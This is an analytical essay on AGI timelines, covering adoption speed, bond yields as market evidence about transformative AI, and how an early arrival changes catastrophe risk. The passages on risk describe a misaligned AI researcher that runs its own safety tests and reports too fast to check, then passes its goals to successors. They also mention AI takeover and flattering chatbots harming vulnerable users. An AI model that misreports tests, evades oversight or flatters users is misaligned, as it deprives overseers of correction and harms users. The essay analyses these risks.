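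AI could speed up the cognitive work involved in adoption. It would have less effect on how long a regulator must observe a medical device, how long a contract lasts or whether customers trust a machine. If cognitive work accounted for 80% of a ten-year adoption process and AI made that part 20 times as fast, adoption would take 8 ÷ 20 + 2 = 2.4 years. If cognitive work accounted for only 40%, adoption would take 6.2 years.

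The evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 12-fold in a year, so some customers are adopting AI very quickly. But in November, the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI was about $131 billion, only about 0.4% of US GDP. *AI's market path will get bumpier* (El-Erian, 2026) describes adoption as broad but shallow, because AI has yet to change how most firms work. In August, an investment manager put economic growth at 1.5–2%, which shows no sign of an economy-wide AI boom.

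For now, both sides would expect these figures. Even if AI companies' revenue keeps growing several-fold a year, it will stay small relative to GDP for another year or two. If TED-AI arrived in 2027 and GDP growth was still around 2% in 2030, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

### Interest rates as evidence about the date

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might provide a check on forecasters. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that both explosive growth and human extinction should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, as do people who expect to die. Borrowers must then offer higher rates to attract lenders. In a simple model,

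real interest rate = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + *γ* × growth in consumption

where *γ* describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% a year adds 28 percentage points to the rate. Chow and colleagues use 30% growth as their definition of transformative AI that goes well. They also found that, in data from inflation-linked bonds and from surveys covering 89 countries, higher expected growth did go with higher long-term real rates.

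In the January 2023 post that introduced the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Rates should rise by much less than 28 points if investors consider AGI possible but not certain. Suppose growth has a probability *p* of jumping to 30% at the end of 2028. If it does, the payout from a 30-year bond would be worth almost nothing to people then, because they would be thousands of times richer. The bond's price today would therefore fall to about 1 − *p* times its normal price, and its yearly yield would rise by about −ln(1 − *p*) ÷ 30. A ten-year bond would keep about a tenth of its normal value in the AGI case, because it covers only eight years of very fast growth.

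| Chance of 30% growth from the end of 2028 | Rise in 30-year real yield | Rise in 10-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 5.9 points |

*AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported that 30-year US real yields had climbed to around 3% by August 2026, close to an 18-year high. If the yield would otherwise have been 2%, the extra percentage point would correspond to about a 26% chance of explosive growth. But that calculation attributes the whole increase to AI's expected effects, and the increase has several other possible explanations.

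One explanation for the rising yields is that borrowers were competing for money. Large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, while the US government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP. Jacob Manoukian, a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, was more optimistic in Yasmin (2026), *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, suggesting that investors might be expecting AI to raise productivity. He meant a better productivity cycle, which is far short of 30% growth.

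Two autumn sell-offs in AI shares provide conflicting evidence on these explanations. Yields fell sharply in October as AI shares dropped, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). That could mean AI had been pushing yields up, but frightened investors also buy government bonds for safety, which lowers yields. Long-term yields barely moved during the second sell-off, in early November. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, took this as evidence that government debt had caused the earlier rise.

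METR published its report on Anthropic that same week. If bond investors had reacted by raising their estimate of the chance of explosive growth from 20% to 50%, 30-year yields should have risen by about 1.6 percentage points, which would have been easy to see. Either investors had not noticed the report, or they did not believe that automated AI research would soon lead to explosive growth, or the theory behind the calculation is wrong.

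### Why do yields fall when AI improves?

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the theory. It examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner. Good news about AI progress therefore coincided with lower interest rates, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument implies higher ones.

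In the simple model with *γ* at 2, a decline of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth would account for the average fall (2 × 0.049 ≈ 0.1). So would a decline of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Both explanations seem odd, since a more capable AI would presumably make faster growth and extreme outcomes more likely.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss explanations that avoid this problem. If AI's profits go mainly to rich shareholders, people who hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer and want to save more. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, that models this and finds that growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), however, people competed to accumulate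 wealth before AI arrived, and interest rates rose well before any breakthrough. Whether rates rise or fall in these models depends on how people expect AI to change the distribution of wealth.

Howard Kung and James Paron, two finance researchers, suggest another reason yields might fall in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. AI-driven growth would increase tax revenue, which makes government debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which builds on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, compares releases of open models, which anyone can download, with releases of closed ones. According to Andrews and Farboodi, yields fell around closed releases but rose around open ones. This would fit an explanation based on who receives the gains, since the benefits of open models should be spread more widely.

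Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises the objection that "economic growth" is not really one thing, since growth could also change what people can buy. Someone who expects ten times as much of today's goods has little reason to save, while someone who expects to be able to buy an extra 50 years of healthy life has a strong reason to.

Investors who are sure AGI will arrive early can't easily correct the market. They could bet that interest rates will rise, but the winnings would be worthless if AI kills everyone and would matter little if it makes everyone rich. They might reasonably spend more now instead, but a few people doing so would hardly affect a market this large.

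Interest rates are therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. They haven't risen dramatically, which suggests that most investors don't expect 30% growth within a few years, but a small rise or fall could have many causes. Comparing yields on bonds of different maturities would be more informative, because an early date should raise 10-year yields much more than 30-year yields, while worry about long-run government debt should mostly affect 30-year yields.

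### Does an early date add risk or bring it forward?

Suppose superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, no matter when it arrives. Someone who gives it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, roughly Kokotajlo's view, would estimate a 15% chance that it arrives by then and causes a catastrophe. Someone who gives it a 20% chance, like Erdil, would estimate 6%. But if both are sure it will arrive eventually, both put the total risk at 30%, so the earlier date only brings the risk forward.

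A higher chance of early arrival raises the total risk only if an early arrival is more dangerous than a late one. If the risk is 40% for an arrival before 2029 and 20% for a later one, the first forecaster's total is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%, and the second's is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 20% = 24%. Their totals now differ by six points, but the part that comes from an arrival before 2029 differs by 12 points (20% against 8%).

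An early arrival could be more dangerous because people would have less time to prepare. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, machine learning researchers' median response was a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey's median date for such AI was almost 40 years away. Respondents may well have expected researchers to solve many safety problems in that time, so the 10% doesn't necessarily apply to an arrival in 2027.

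Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), that is, to make sure it pursues the goals its developers intend. A misaligned SAR would be especially dangerous because its job is to build the next AI. It could choose the training methods, run the safety tests and report the results, all too fast for people to check. It might then give its successors its own goals, and people would lose their best chance to correct the mistake.

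An early date also leaves less time to improve security. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A theft would erase the American lead of several months, which a cautious company could otherwise use for safety work. Stronger security takes years to build, so each year of delay should help if companies use the time to build it.

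If SAR came in 2032 instead of 2027, legislators would also have more time to evaluate and amend early rules such as those in California's SB 27.

In November, Christiano warned that an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control to misaligned AI in a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. He is sometimes described as expecting human extinction, but when Patel introduced him that way, he said he didn't think everyone would probably be dead in that time.

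### Reasons to think the danger is smaller

Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that software improvements alone will cause an intelligence explosion within three years. He and Kokotajlo also disagree about how future AI systems would treat people, and about how strongly the generally good behaviour of current systems bears on that. Current behaviour is some evidence, since it shows that training can produce good behaviour. It is weaker evidence about AI powerful enough to ignore its developers, because nobody has been able to test how such AI would behave. Both nevertheless agreed that even Erdil's probabilities were high enough to require a serious plan.

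Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can predict AI's social effects from the technology alone. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that widely predicted dangers, such as AI manipulating elections, had not occurred, while the harm from chatbots that flatter vulnerable users surprised most observers. This is a good reason to distrust detailed scenarios, but it doesn't favour a low estimate of risk over a high one, because unexpected harms count too.

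Slow adoption protects against some dangers more than others. If hospitals, banks and armies adopt AI slowly, they have time to notice its faults before they depend on it. But an AI company can hand its own research to AI without waiting for anyone else, and Anthropic has already handed over a large share of its work. A company could therefore lose control of its research even if economic growth stayed at 2% and there were few AI lawyers. Economists' modest growth forecasts are not evidence that this risk is low.

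### Early dates and fast takeoffs

An early date and a fast takeoff can each occur without the other, though people often treat them as one danger. AI might automate research in 2027 and then improve slowly for a decade, or automate it in 2040 and reach superintelligence within months. An early date leaves people less time to prepare before SAR arrives, while a fast takeoff leaves them less time afterwards to study a real SAR and correct their mistakes.

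In the AI Futures Model, feedback is strong in 35% of runs with a superhuman coder in 2027, compared with 17% of all runs. This difference suggests a way to separate the effect of an early date from the effect of strong feedback. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 30% when feedback is that strong and 10% when it is weaker.

| Assumption | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
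| All dates | 0.17 × 30% + 0.83 × 10% | 13.4% |
| 2027, with the same preparation | 0.35 × 30% + 0.65 × 10% | 17.0% |
| 2027, with poor preparation raising both risks by half | 0.35 × 45% + 0.65 × 15% | 25.5% |

In this example, the early date raises the risk by 12 points. Fewer than four come from its link with fast takeoff, and the rest come from poor preparation. Someone who thinks current safety research is achieving little would give a lower estimate for the effect of poor preparation, because a few more years of that research wouldn't help much.

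A later date could make takeoff more dangerous. If the supply of chips keeps growing, a company that automates research in 2035 could run far more AI researchers than one that does so in 2027, and progress might jump further before anyone could respond. A hostile AI would also have more robots to control, whereas a superintelligence in 2027 would still depend on people to run power stations and chip factories. These risks offset some of the benefit of waiting, but they probably matter less if governments and companies use the extra years to improve security and learn how to check an AI's goals.
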